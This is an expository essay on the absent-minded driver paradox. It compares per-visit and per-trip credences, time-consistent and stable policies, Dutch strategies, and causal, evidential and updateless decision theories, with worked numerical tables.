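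Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, also derive the formula 1/(1 + p). In most decisions, the probabilities can be worked out before the choice. A traveller deciding whether to take an umbrella can first estimate the chance of rain, since taking the umbrella does not affect the weather. But the driver can be at Y only if he continued at X, so how he decides affects how often he is there. Piccione and Rubinstein make a related point at the end of their paper. Savage's theory, a standard foundation for maximising expected payoff, requires that states of the world not depend on what the agent does, and "being at the second intersection" fails this condition.

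A driver who has not chosen a policy could average over the possible ones. If he thought his probability p of continuing was equally likely to be 2/3 or 1, he would expect an average of 5/6 visits to Y per trip, and his per-visit credence in X would be 1/(1 + 5/6) = 6/11. But this credence is partly a prediction of his own choice. Once he settles on 2/3 and is sure that he follows it at both intersections, he must replace 6/11 with 3/5. If he mistakenly believed that he always continued, he would give X a credence of 1/2, and he would find from a tally of his visits that this was too low.

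Halpern and Pass avoid the dependence differently. Their approach, as Milano and Perea report it, requires the driver to give X probability 1 whatever his policy. Milano and Perea object that this removes the uncertainty that makes him absent-minded. It also fits the frequencies badly, since under the best policy a driver who was always certain of being at X would be wrong on 600 of his 1,500 visits.

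Once the driver has fixed p = 2/3, his credence that he is at X depends only on how he counts. If he counts by visits, it is 3/5. He can calculate this in the bar, and it is the same at X and Y. He must recalculate it when he considers other values of p, since each gives a different credence.

### Whether "I am at X" is an event

Some writers reject both 3/5 and 2/3 because they think the driver has no probability of being at X at all. Ape in the coat, in *no you dont need self locating evidence*, gives the premise of one such argument. In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes of an experiment, which can be read as a statement that is either true or false each time the experiment runs. For example, "The die lands on an even number" is true on some rolls and false on others.

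A commenter under Wei Dai's post on the driver applies this test to "I am at X and not at Y". If one run of the experiment is one trip, the statement fails because on 600 of the 900 trips the driver is at X at one time and at Y at another, so the trip as a whole does not make it true or false. "I am at X or Y" passes, but it is true on every trip. The commenter concludes that the driver learns nothing when he sees an intersection, that his probabilities stay as they were in the bar, and that no conflict with his plan can arise.

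dadadarren reaches a similar conclusion by another argument. In this view, "here" and "today" are basic notions that a person grasps directly from his own perspective. They do not present his location as one member of some larger class, so there is no class over which to spread a probability. Questions about how often the driver visits X over many trips make sense, but "How likely is it that *here* is X?" does not.

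One can answer the argument about events by choosing smaller outcomes. Milano and Perea divide each trip into two periods. In the first, the driver reaches X. In the second, he either reaches Y or is already on the road beyond the first exit. Three possible trips with two periods each make six outcomes, and the 900 trips contain 1,800 dated moments.

| Trip | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
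| Exits at X | at X: 300 | in the disastrous area: 300 |
| Exits at Y | at X: 200 | at Y: 200 |
| Continues at both | at X: 400 | at Y: 400 |

Exactly one of these six possibilities holds at any moment. "I am at X" is now an ordinary event, made up of the three possibilities in the first column. When the driver sees an intersection, he learns that he is not in the disastrous area. That removes 300 moments and leaves 1,500, of which 900 are at X, so the usual rule for updating on evidence gives 3/5. On this account, seeing an intersection does give the driver new information, although he always knew that he would see one. Ackermans's dream plays the same role for Beauty, because it gives her a moment at which she has not yet ruled out the day she sleeps through.

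Piccione and Rubinstein already suggest that one can derive consistent beliefs from a probability space that includes the time. Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* represents Sleeping Beauty within a standard Bayesian framework and defends the thirder's answer. JBlack, commenting on Ape in the coat's *Semantic Disagreement of Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2024), also insists that credences in Sleeping Beauty need no new kind of probability space, because the standard definitions already cover them.

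Dated moments therefore answer the claim that no such event can exist, but they do not settle how probable it is. Milano and Perea assume that the two periods of a trip are equally likely, even when the driver spends the second in the disastrous area. If he instead gave those trips' whole weight to the first period, he would get the per-trip credence of 2/3. He would also get 2/3 if he kept the equal weights but updated by *imaging*, which moves the probability of each ruled-out possibility to the most similar one that remains. He would then move the weight of the 300 moments in the disastrous area to X on the same trips, giving X the weight of 1,200 of the 1,800 moments. Baratgin and Walliser, in *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, find the same pattern in Sleeping Beauty, where Elga's and Lewis's answers differ by a single parameter in her prior probabilities. They consider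 Elga's more natural and hold that the driver's case supports it.

Ackermans gives an example that counts against moving probability in this way. You do not know which day of June it is and consider all thirty equally likely. Someone tosses a coin and hides the result. If it is heads, and today is not June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds pass and you are still alive. Ordinary updating now gives heads a credence of only 1/31. If you instead moved the probability of every fatal case to "heads, and it is June 1", you would still give heads 1/2, which is absurd. A defender of per-trip credence could reply that the date of the toss is a fact about the world, so "heads on June 1" and "heads on June 5" belong to different possible histories, whereas the driver's two periods belong to the same trip. The example is therefore a clearer objection to a general policy of shifting probability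 than to the driver's use of it.

dadadarren's objection survives the change of outcomes, because it concerns whether the driver may think of his present moment as one of the 1,500 at all. In the discussion under dadadarren's post, JBlack replaces the driver with several people who reason identically and assigns them to the intersections at random. Each can then work out the probability of having a given intersection from the lottery alone. dadadarren accepts probabilities of that kind but denies that they are self-locating, and so denies that they show anything about a single driver who asks where "here" is.

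Both sides can agree that 60% of the driver's visits are to X, but they disagree about whether he may use that frequency as his credence that this visit is to X. It seems reasonable for him to do so, since he knows how the visits divide and has no information that sets this one apart. If he refuses, he can still tell his passenger that he would be right on 60% of his visits if he always said "this is X", but he can't tell her how likely it is that the intersection in front of them is X.

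## Calculations at the intersection that give the wrong policy

Suppose the driver accepts that his credence in being at X should be 3/5, which matches his record of visits. Two natural ways of using this credence to decide whether to turn off lead him away from p = 2/3. He can keep the credence fixed while he looks for a better p, or he can let it change with p and look for the p with the highest average payoff per visit.

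### Choosing a new p with a fixed credence

At the intersection, the driver asks which p would be best from now on. Let a be his credence that he is at X. If he is at X, the whole trip is still ahead of him and is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at Y, he has one choice left and can expect 4(1 − p) + p, which is 4 − 3p. Altogether he expects

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

Piccione and Rubinstein hold a fixed and find the p that maximizes this, which is p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or 0 if a is less than 3/7. With a = 3/5, p is 1/3. The driver calculates that switching from 2/3 to 1/3 will raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he makes the switch whenever he reaches an intersection, his average payoff per trip falls from 4/3 to 1, the same as if he never exited.

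The same reasoning made exiting look twice as good as continuing when he had only deterministic policies. The formula gives 2/3 only if a = 1, so he keeps to his plan only if he is certain that he has not yet passed X. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable.

He can't settle on 1/3 either. Under that policy his per-visit credence in X is 3/4, and the formula then gives 1/2. If he adopts 1/2, his credence becomes 2/3 and the formula gives 5/12. In general, a driver who starts from p and uses the per-visit credence for p gets 2/3 − p/2. His answers alternate above and below 4/9, each half as far from it as the one before.

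The only p that reproduces itself is 4/9, with an ex ante value of 32/27, or about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein, who state it as exiting with probability 5/9, call it the only *time-consistent* policy. They mean that a driver who follows it, and whose beliefs are consistent with it, never reaches an intersection where another policy for the rest of the trip looks better. The policy with the highest ex ante value fails this test.

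The driver gets 1.8 by combining the new policy's payoffs with the old policy's visits over 900 trips, 900 to X and 600 to Y. But he reasons the same way at X, so he has already switched policies by the time he reaches Y. With p = 1/3, he exits at X on 600 trips and reaches Y on only 300. He gets home on 200 of those and ends at the motel on 100, for a total payoff of 900, or 1 per trip. His mistake is to treat his credence as independent of his decision, which helps to determine it.

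The error remains when he settles on 4/9, because he uses the credence that fits that policy, 9/13 for being at X, to judge every alternative too. When he considers 2/3, for instance, he assumes that 4/13 of his visits (about 31%) would be to Y, although under that policy 40% would be. One solution Piccione and Rubinstein mention is to stop maximising expected payoff on such beliefs whenever the act affects where the agent is likely to be.

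Milano and Perea give a variant without this dependence. Their driver may fail to notice an exit, in which case he drives past it and forgets it. Before the trip, he assigns probabilities to missing neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. If he plans to exit, he gets home only if he misses just the first exit. When he notices an exit, he learns that he will not miss both. Missing both would have taken him to the motel whatever he planned, so the plan that was best before the trip is still best. His plan does not affect which exits he misses, so he can safely hold those probabilities fixed while he compares plans.

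### Maximising the payoff per visit

The original driver can try to repair his calculation by letting the credence change with p. If he replaces a with 1/(1 + p), his expected payoff at an intersection becomes

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p).

This is the average payoff of the trip in progress, taken over all his visits to intersections. It is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1 ≈ 0.53, which has an ex ante value of about 1.28. That is better than the 1.19 he gets with p = 4/9, but still less than 4/3.

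Tossing a coin at each intersection gives nearly the same result as a probability of 0.53 and makes the arithmetic easier. The table compares 900 trips under the best policy with 900 under the coin toss.

| | p = 2/3 | p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips to the disastrous area (0) | 300 | 450 |
| Trips home (4) | 200 | 225 |
| Trips to the motel (1) | 400 | 225 |
| Total payoff | 1,200 | 1,125 |
| Payoff per trip | 1.33 | 1.25 |
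| Visits to intersections | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Total, adding the trip's payoff at every visit | 2,400 | 2,250 |
| Payoff per visit | 1.60 | 1.67 |

The coin has a lower average payoff per trip than the best policy, but a higher average per visit to an intersection. Every trip that ends at home or at the motel passes two intersections, so the per-visit average counts its payoff twice, although the driver receives it once. A trip to the disastrous area passes one intersection, so it counts once. Under the best policy, a third of his trips end in the disastrous area, but only a fifth of his visits belong to those trips. The per-visit average therefore understates the risk of turning off too early and makes exiting look more attractive than it is.

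The answer of 0.53 would be right for a different driver, one who received the trip's payoff at every intersection and could pass only a fixed number of intersections in his life. A short trip would benefit him by leaving more intersections for later trips. The absent-minded driver has no such reason to save intersections.

The calculation with a fixed credence also counts the effect of p at Y twice. When the driver evaluates p assuming he is at X, he includes its effect at Y, and he then adds that effect again assuming he is already at Y. This double counting is why letting the credence change raises p only to 0.53.

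### Why the trip looks more valuable once it has begun

The driver's expected payoff rises when he reaches an intersection, even if he never considers changing his policy. In the bar, the best policy is worth 4/3. At an intersection, he has a credence of 3/5 that he is at X, where the policy is still worth 4/3, and 2/5 that he is at Y, where it is worth 2, so its expected value is 1.6. All that has happened is that he has reached an intersection, as he knew he would. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, treat this as a paradox in its own right. They point out that in the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but that he would refuse the same offer once he had set off.

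Grove and Halpern conclude that the expected value of a game partway through play is not well defined when the player is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe Grove and Halpern's comparison of the two kinds of credence in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics. At an intersection, the trip is worth 4/3 with per-trip credence, the same as at the start, and 1.6 with per-visit credence.

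Per-trip credence removes the puzzle only if the driver uses it throughout, including for how the die will fall at X. If he takes his credence of 2/3 in X from the per-trip method but uses the die's odds for what happens next, he calculates an expected payoff of 14/9, which is again more than 4/3.

A higher offer shows what is wrong with acting on 1.6. Suppose someone offers the driver 1.5 at every intersection to abandon the trip. He compares 1.5 with 1.6, refuses, and averages 4/3, when accepting would have given him 1.5 at X on every trip. If the offers are instead rare and come at randomly chosen visits, some will reach him at Y when he received none at X. He is then right to refuse 1.5, because the trips he would give up are worth 1.6 on average.

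So 1.6 is a correct average over visits, but it is not the driver's expected payoff per trip. Aumann, Hart and Perry make a related point about a passenger in *The Forgetful Passenger*. The car continues with probability 1/2 at each intersection, and a $30 ticket pays $100 if the car goes past both exits. That happens on a quarter of trips, so a ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average. A passenger who cannot tell the intersections apart and buys a ticket at each one gains $5 per trip on average, because she holds two winning tickets whenever the car goes past both exits. The two results are consistent because buying a ticket at each intersection is a different bet from buying one at the start. Each of her winning tickets pays a separate prize, but the driver gets only one payoff per trip, even if he reaches both intersections.

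The driver can therefore raise his estimate without having a reason to act differently. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz likewise accepts that the driver values his strategy differently on the road, even though the driver expected the change in his circumstances. Rabinowicz argues that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning the strategy.

### A program that asks for confirmation

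Piccione and Rubinstein do not think the case for departing from the plan rests on a simple mistake. In their reply, they imagine a program that takes the payoffs of a problem like the driver's and calculates the rational probability of continuing. The driver runs it at each intersection and, after seeing its answer, must type Y or N. If he types Y, the program carries out the answer. If he types N, he erases the program and installs another, which continues with some different probability p* at this intersection and any later one.

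It seems a rational driver should type Y whatever p* is, because the program has already found the rational policy. Suppose its answer is 2/3, and the driver assumes he typed Y at any earlier intersection. His credence in being at X is then 3/5, and typing Y is worth 1.6. But typing N looks better for every p* between 0 and 2/3, and if p* is 1/3 it seems worth 1.8. The program's answer would have to be 4/9 for typing N never to look better than typing Y.

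A common objection does not apply to Piccione and Rubinstein's example. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, insist that a driver at one intersection can determine his action only there, so he should not choose a p for later visits as well. In the example he can choose for later visits, because the new program will still be running when he reaches Y.

However, it does not answer the objection about credence. If the driver types N because of this calculation, he would have typed N at X for the same reason. But his credence of 2/5 in being at Y assumes that he typed Y at X. Always typing N is worth 4p* − 3p*², which is less than 4/3 for every p* other than 2/3.

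His reasoning would be correct if the question appeared only rarely, at visits picked at random. He could then face it at Y without having faced it at X, where he would have followed the old policy. If p* were 1/3, typing N would gain him 0.2 on average each time the question appeared, and a UDT driver in the bar would plan to type it. The calculation fails for the original driver because he has the same thought at every intersection.

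Piccione and Rubinstein admit that it is easy to devise a test that 4/9 fails. For example, suppose the program's answer is 4/9 and p* is 2/3. The driver types Y, as his calculation recommends, and averages 1.19, but he would average 4/3 if he typed N.

### Lipman and Binmore on departing from the plan

According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Barton Lipman and Ken Binmore both argue that a driver can reasonably choose something other than the best ex ante policy. In *More Absentmindedness* (1997), Lipman tries to reconcile several of the rival analyses. Piccione and Rubinstein report that he describes a driver who assumes he will follow the p he now picks at this intersection and any later one, which leads to 4/9. Lipman objects to the idea that there is "one true way" to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees his situation. Binmore holds that the right way to proceed will remain mysterious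 until theorists have satisfactory models of players as algorithms.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree with both of them. Aumann, Hart and Perry had written that it would take a "mysterious psychic process" for the driver to control his action at an intersection other than the one he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking what mysterious process convinces him that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later, in circumstances that will look identical.

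This is a fair question for anyone who holds the driver's other acts fixed, but it also counts against 4/9. The driver can't tell X from Y, so if changing his mind now is evidence that he will do the same at Y, it is also evidence that he did the same at X. Lipman's driver assumes that if he is at X, he will also follow the new policy at Y, but that if he is at Y, he followed the old policy at X. He could defend this on causal grounds, since his decision may affect later visits but cannot affect earlier ones. That defense would not make it true that he followed the old policy at X.

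Lipman's more modest claim still holds. A theorist can coherently describe an agent who sees his situation this way, and 4/9 is the stable answer for that agent, even though his average payoff will be lower than it could be. Binmore's demand for an algorithm seems to support 2/3, at least if the driver is an algorithm like Wei Dai's S, because any change to S affects what happens at both intersections.

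### Milano and Perea's case for 0.53

Milano and Perea argue that a rational driver at an intersection should continue with probability 0.53. Five of their six dated possibilities remain when the driver sees an intersection, and he chooses the probability of continuing that has the highest expected payoff over those five. These possibilities have the same weights as his visits, so he is maximising the payoff per visit. They note that Schwarz reached the same number by combining EDT with per-visit credence, but they do not rely on EDT themselves.

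Milano and Perea agree that 2/3 is best in the bar and see no inconsistency in preferring 0.53 on the road, because the driver has learned something in between. But he can predict how his credence will change. Under the best policy, his credence in the bar that he will end up at home or at the motel is 2/3, and he knows it will be 4/5 at an intersection. This may seem to violate Reflection, the principle that a person who knows what credence he will have later must adopt it now. Following Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, they reply that Reflection does not apply when the person will be unable to recognise the later time when it comes.

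Their strongest argument concerns *Dutch strategies*, which are sets of bets that someone accepts at different times and that together lose money whatever happens. Call a trip safe if it ends at home or at the motel. A safe trip passes two intersections, so the driver makes any bet available at intersections twice, while a trip to the disastrous area includes it once. Consider a driver who follows the best policy and keeps a credence of 2/3 in a safe trip when he reaches an intersection, as the per-trip method requires. He will accept both of these bets:

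- In the bar, he wins $15 if the trip is safe and loses $25 if it is not.
- At each intersection, he loses $10 if the trip is safe and wins $21 if it is not.

Each bet looks favourable when he accepts it, but together they lose him money on either trip. On a safe trip he wins $15 and loses $20, and on a trip to the disastrous area he loses $25 and wins $21. With a per-visit credence of 4/5 in a safe trip, he would refuse the bet at the intersection.

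Milano and Perea prove in general that, for bets of this form, a driver who judges each bet by itself is immune to a sure loss exactly when his odds on a safe trip double between the bar and the intersection. Under the best policy, those odds are 2 to 1 in the bar and 4 to 1 at the intersection.

This is a good argument for per-visit credence in a driver who bets in this way, but it gives him no reason to prefer 0.53 to 2/3. Per-visit odds are double the odds in the bar under every policy that leaves both endings possible. A driver with per-visit credences who plans to continue with probability 2/3 and follows that plan is as safe from these bets as one who does the same with 0.53. Milano and Perea's theorem does not imply their claim that committing to 2/3 would expose him to a Dutch strategy. He would be exposed if he expected in the bar to follow 2/3 but then continued with probability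 0.53, because his odds would be 2 to 1 in the bar and only about 2.2 to 1 at the intersection.

The case for 0.53 therefore depends on a separate assumption, that the driver should choose whatever has the highest expected payoff on his updated beliefs. Milano and Perea can say that he now has no other beliefs to base his choice on, but this does not answer the objection about double counting. Their model attaches the full payoff of a trip to each of the two moments when he might be choosing, although he receives it only once. Over 900 trips, he would collect about 1,148 with 0.53 and 1,200 with 2/3.

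They accept that a driver who had to fix p permanently in the bar should pick 2/3. If he can choose on the road, they think he cannot rationally commit to either number, because he would regret 2/3 at the intersection and 0.53 is worse by his beliefs in the bar. But the regret comes from comparing payoffs per visit. At the intersection he can still compare the expected payoff of a whole trip under each policy, and if he does, he has no reason to regret 2/3.

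## Choosing at the intersection so that the choice agrees with the policy

The driver at the intersection can use his credence of 3/5 and still keep to p = 2/3 if he considers changing only what he does at this visit, rather than his p from now on. He asks whether he would gain by that change, assuming that he follows his policy at the other intersection. Aumann, Hart and Perry propose this check in *The Absent-Minded Driver* and call a policy that passes it *action-optimal*.

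### Changing one act and holding the other fixed

Suppose the driver follows the best policy, so his credence is 3/5 that he is at X and 2/5 that he is at Y. If he exits, he gets 0 at X and 4 at Y, for an expected payoff of 8/5. If he continues, he gets 1 if he is at Y. If he is at X, he goes on to Y, where his policy gives him 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. The two acts tie, so no other way of choosing at this visit would do better than rolling the die as planned.

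The table repeats the calculation for other policies. The last column gives the slope of V(p), which is how fast the ex ante value rises as p increases.

| Policy p | Credence in X | Exiting here | Continuing here | Slope of V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5/6 | 6/11 | 1.82 | 1.27 | −1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

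A policy is *stable* if no change of action at a single visit would improve on it, given the credences the policy implies. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a policy "modified multiself consistent", and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, call it a CDT equilibrium. In the driver's problem, only 2/3 is stable. The answers he reached by other calculations, 4/9 and 0.53, are not stable because a driver following either would gain by continuing for certain at the current visit.

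### Why the check finds the top of the curve

In every row of the table, continuing looks better when the slope is positive and worse when it is negative. To see why, imagine for a moment that the driver could continue with probability x at X and a different probability y at Y. The trip would then be worth

4x(1 − y) + xy = 4x − 3xy.

If he raises x slightly, this value grows at the rate 4 − 3y. If he raises y slightly, it changes at the rate −3x. The real driver has to use the same p at both intersections, so raising p does both at once:

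slope of V(p) = 1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p.

One term is the gain from continuing at X, and the other is the loss from continuing at Y. Exiting at X earns him 0, while continuing earns 4 − 3p, his average payoff from following the policy once he reaches Y. He visits X once on every trip, so this gain has a weight of 1. Continuing at Y earns him 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3. He reaches Y on a fraction p of his trips, so this loss has a weight of p.

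The per-visit credences, 1/(1 + p) for X and p/(1 + p) for Y, are these same weights divided by their total. So when the driver uses them to calculate his expected gain from continuing here instead of exiting, he gets (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope divided by his average number of visits per trip. The gain therefore has the same sign as the slope and is zero at the same value of p.

A count over 900 trips under the best policy gives the same result. The driver visits X 900 times, and each time continuing is worth 2 more than exiting. He visits Y 600 times, and each time continuing is worth 3 less. The gains and losses each total 1,800.

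This also explains why the check avoids the double counting that led to 0.53. The driver still sums over visits, and 8/5 is still not what a trip is worth to him. But he is now comparing acts, and he counts for each visit only the difference his act there makes. What he does at Y affects the comparison at X only through the policy he takes as given.

The check shows which way he should adjust p but not how far. At p = 1/2, continuing at the current intersection looks better than exiting by 2/3. If he concluded that he should continue at every visit, his average payoff would fall from 1.25 to 1. A small step is safe. For example, moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 raises V(p) by about 0.01, as expected from the slope of 1.

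Piccione and Rubinstein point out that per-trip credence doesn't work here. Under the best policy, it gives X a credence of 2/3, so exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so the driver would want to depart from the plan. The weights 2/3 and 1/3 are not in proportion to how often he visits the two intersections, so the gain he calculates is no longer proportional to the slope of the policy's expected payoff.

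### The general result

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any decision problem like the driver's, with any number of information sets and actions, every policy with the highest ex ante value is stable for an agent with per-visit credences.

Extending the argument about slopes shows why. If we shift a little probability from an action the best policy uses to another action, at an information set the policy reaches, the ex ante value changes at a certain rate. To find that rate, we multiply the probability of reaching each decision point in the set by the gain from switching actions at that point alone, then add the results. Per-visit credences are proportional to these probabilities, so if the agent expected to gain by switching at a single visit, the sum would be positive. A slightly altered policy would then beat the best one, which is impossible.

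*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the approach to games with several forgetful players. It defines four versions of the equilibrium, from weakest to strictest, and shows that every finite game has at least one of each.

Piccione and Rubinstein find it intuitive, but not universally valid, to hold the other act fixed. They think the same of the assumption behind 4/9, that the driver will also follow his new rule later. That may be fair as psychology, but the first assumption better suits a driver who wants a high average payoff, because holding the other act fixed gives him the slope of V(p), while applying his new rule to a later visit but not an earlier one does not.

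In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein describe two other responses to their paper that reach 2/3 in different ways. Halpern supposes that a driver who reviews his plan is certain that he is at X, the only belief for which the fixed-credence calculation gives 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the driver might be certain because he takes his wish to change the plan as a sign that he has not had the chance before. But they object that he should then also learn something from having no wish to change it, and that nothing would entitle him to rule out Y.

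Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who want the same thing. Either is equally likely to act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, their only equilibrium is the driver's best policy. But the game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. This gets them home half the time, for an average payoff of 2, which is more than the driver can average with any policy. The driver can't copy this arrangement because the same policy applies at both intersections, so Gilboa's game is not quite the driver's problem.

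### Causal and evidential reasoning with either credence

The successful version of the check is causal, because the driver holds his act at the other visit fixed, and it uses per-visit credence. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) examines this and the three other pairings of a decision theory with a credence, and finds that each of the four leads to a different solution.

| Decision theory | Credence | Resulting p | Ex ante value | What singles out this p |
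|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | per-visit | 2/3 | 1.33 | exiting and continuing tie |
| CDT | per-trip | about 0.74 | 1.32 | exiting and continuing tie |
| EDT | per-visit | about 0.53 | 1.28 | highest payoff per visit |
| EDT | per-trip | 2/3 | 1.33 | highest payoff per trip |

The evidential driver with per-trip credence has the easiest calculation. He takes his choice of p as a sign that he uses p at both intersections. His credences give each of the three possible trips its ordinary probability, so his expected payoff at the intersection is 4p − 3p², as in the bar. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* pairs EDT in general with this credence, which it calls "generalized double halving". He must average over whole trips, however. If he took only his credence in X from the per-trip method and then used the die's odds for the rest of the trip, he would settle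 on a p of about 0.58.

For the causal driver with per-trip credence, the gain from continuing at this visit is (1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − 3p/2, which is zero at p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74. He overestimates how often he is at X, where continuing is good, so he continues too often.

Even this answer depends on how he thinks about the die. In his 2008 draft, Schwarz applies the per-trip method to the roll as well, so a driver at X who sets his die to continue with probability b has a credence of only b/(2 − b) that it will tell him to continue. Rolling the die therefore looks worse to him than choosing directly. At b = 0.74, exiting and continuing would each be worth about 1.49 to him, but rolling would be worth only 1.32. If the probability with which he expects to continue is below 0.74, he prefers to continue for certain, and if it is above 0.74, he prefers to exit for certain. So he has no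 stable policy, even though he can randomise. Schwarz also remarks in a blog post, *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, that on one interpretation of the case the driver's decision stays unstable even with randomisation.

Schwarz concluded in the draft that anyone who applies decision theory to such cases had better be a halfer, since EDT with per-trip credence recommends the same choice as the plan. But CDT with per-visit credence recommends that choice too, so agreement with the best policy doesn't support either credence apart from the decision theory it is paired with. The right credence depends on how the driver evaluates his acts. If he counts only what his act causes at each visit, he needs to know how often he makes each kind of visit, whereas if he treats his choice as the one he makes at every intersection on the trip, he needs the probabilities of whole trips.

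The two rows that give 2/3 also differ in the driver's preferences. The evidential driver strictly prefers 2/3 to any other p, but the causal driver, once he expects to follow 2/3, is indifferent between exiting, continuing and rolling the die. Schwarz finds this unsatisfying because it is unclear how a driver who knows he is indifferent at every intersection can be sure that he will use 2/3. The check also doesn't rank the other values of p, and the driver would need that ranking if he had to pay for a die or had only a few values to choose from.

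Part of the answer is that the indifference corrects itself. If the driver suspects that he tends to exit too often, continuing looks better to him, and if he suspects that he tends to continue too often, exiting does. According to *Lost memories and useless coins*, his state of mind is stable whenever his expected probability of continuing is 2/3, even if he hasn't made up his mind. This explains why his expectation would settle at 2/3, but it gives him no reason to roll the die. A UDT driver has a reason, because the best policy is to roll it. For him, the check only confirms that his credences give him no reason to do anything else.

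### Accurate credences and a bad policy

The general result runs in one direction only. The best policy is always stable, but a stable policy need not be the best. Suppose the first exit now leads to a decent inn, worth 2, the second exit to the disastrous area, worth 0, and the driver's home is at the end of the highway, worth 3. Then

V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3p²,

and three policies are stable.

| Policy p | Credence in X | Exiting here | Continuing here | V(p) |
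|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A driver who always exits is certain that he is at X. He works out that if he continued just this once, he would exit at Y as usual and end up in the disastrous area. So he stays at the inn every night, for a payoff of 2, although he could get home every night, for a payoff of 3, by always continuing. Both of his beliefs are correct, but he has to compare whole policies to discover that always continuing is better.

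The policy of 1/3 is worse still. Its value of 5/3 is the lowest that any p can give in this problem. The slope of V(p) is zero at the bottom of a curve as well as at the top, and the check can't tell them apart. (A driver at the bottom would not stay there long. If he came to expect that he continues slightly more often than 1/3 of the time, continuing would look better to him, and the more he expected it the better it would look.)

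Aumann, Hart and Perry know that the check can pass inferior policies. They answer, as quoted by Piccione and Rubinstein, that because of the driver's absent-mindedness "coordination can take place only before he starts out", at the planning stage. But the driver is stuck with an inferior policy only if he takes his present habit as given. As Wei Dai pointed out, he can repeat the planning at any intersection, and each time he will find that p = 1 is worth 3.

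An evidential driver with per-trip credence avoids this trap because he maximises V(p) directly. He can still fall into a similar one when the choices belong to different information sets. Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997) gives an example without absent-mindedness, in which CDT and EDT agree and everyone has the same credences. A player can take 3 at once or play on. If she plays on, she holds 2 and sees whether a random draw came out left or right. She can then keep the 2 or risk it on naming the side that was drawn, but she will have forgotten the draw by the time she names it. A correct answer pays 5 for left and 6 for right.

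Her best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and then name right, which averages 4. But suppose she plans to go on after left, stop after right, and name left, which averages 3.5. When she has to name a side, she correctly infers that the draw was left, because she would have stopped after right. After a draw of right, going on would lose her the 2, because she would name left. The plan is stable because no single change improves it, and she would have to change all three choices together to reach the better one. This difficulty led Wei Dai to have UDT1.1 choose a whole mapping at once.

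Battigalli allows the player slightly more freedom than the basic check does. When she reconsiders her plan, she may also change what she would do in situations the plan would never lead to, but not in those it does lead to, because there she will assume that she has kept to it. Every best policy passes this stricter test, but so does the plan worth 3.5. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that information and instructions differ. An officer in the field may be able to order the artillery to fire even if he cannot describe the enemy's position to them. A player who could send such an order to her later self would not have to keep the inferior plan.

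Sometimes no policy passes the check. If the original driver has no die, he has only two policies, and each gives him a reason at the intersection to do the opposite. This is true even of always continuing, the better of the two. The general result doesn't apply to him because it relies on small changes in probability, which he can't make without a die. The slope of his expected payoff at p = 1 is −2, so he would do better to continue slightly less often if he could.

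A driver who has only a fair coin is no better off. His best policy is to toss it at each intersection, but while following that policy he would gain by continuing at this visit without tossing. Schwarz objects that Aumann, Hart and Perry's solution needs a randomizing device with the right odds. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that a theory of rational choice should apply to whatever options the agent has, and they see no reason why these must include dice. UDT applies unchanged to whatever policies the driver can carry out.

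Schwarz also mistakenly claims that the check fails when the first exit is worth 1 instead of 0, even with every kind of coin available. V(p) is then 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2. At that p, the driver's credence in X is 2/3, and exiting and continuing are both worth 2.

### How hard it is to find a stable policy, or the best one

V(p) contains no power of p higher than the square because the driver makes at most two visits. An agent who can return to the same information set many times, or who has several such sets, faces a longer polynomial in many variables. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier proofs that every problem with imperfect recall is a problem of maximising a polynomial over sets of probabilities, and that every such polynomial is the ex ante value in some problem with imperfect recall. These polynomials can have many peaks.

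Finding the highest peak is therefore hard. Even telling whether some policy reaches a given target value, or whether all of them fall short of it by a fixed margin, is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that always answers quickly on large problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Stable policies are easier to look for. Tewolde and co-authors observed in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* and *Imperfect-Recall Games* that these policies are what optimisation calls Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, where no small permitted change improves the value to a first approximation. A program can approach such a point by moving uphill in small steps.

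The program passes through the tree of possible histories twice to find which change to the policy would raise its expected payoff. The downward pass calculates the probability that the policy reaches each decision point, and the upward pass calculates the expected payoff from that point on. The probabilities from the downward pass are the weights in the slope formula, so dividing them by their total gives the agent's per-visit credences.

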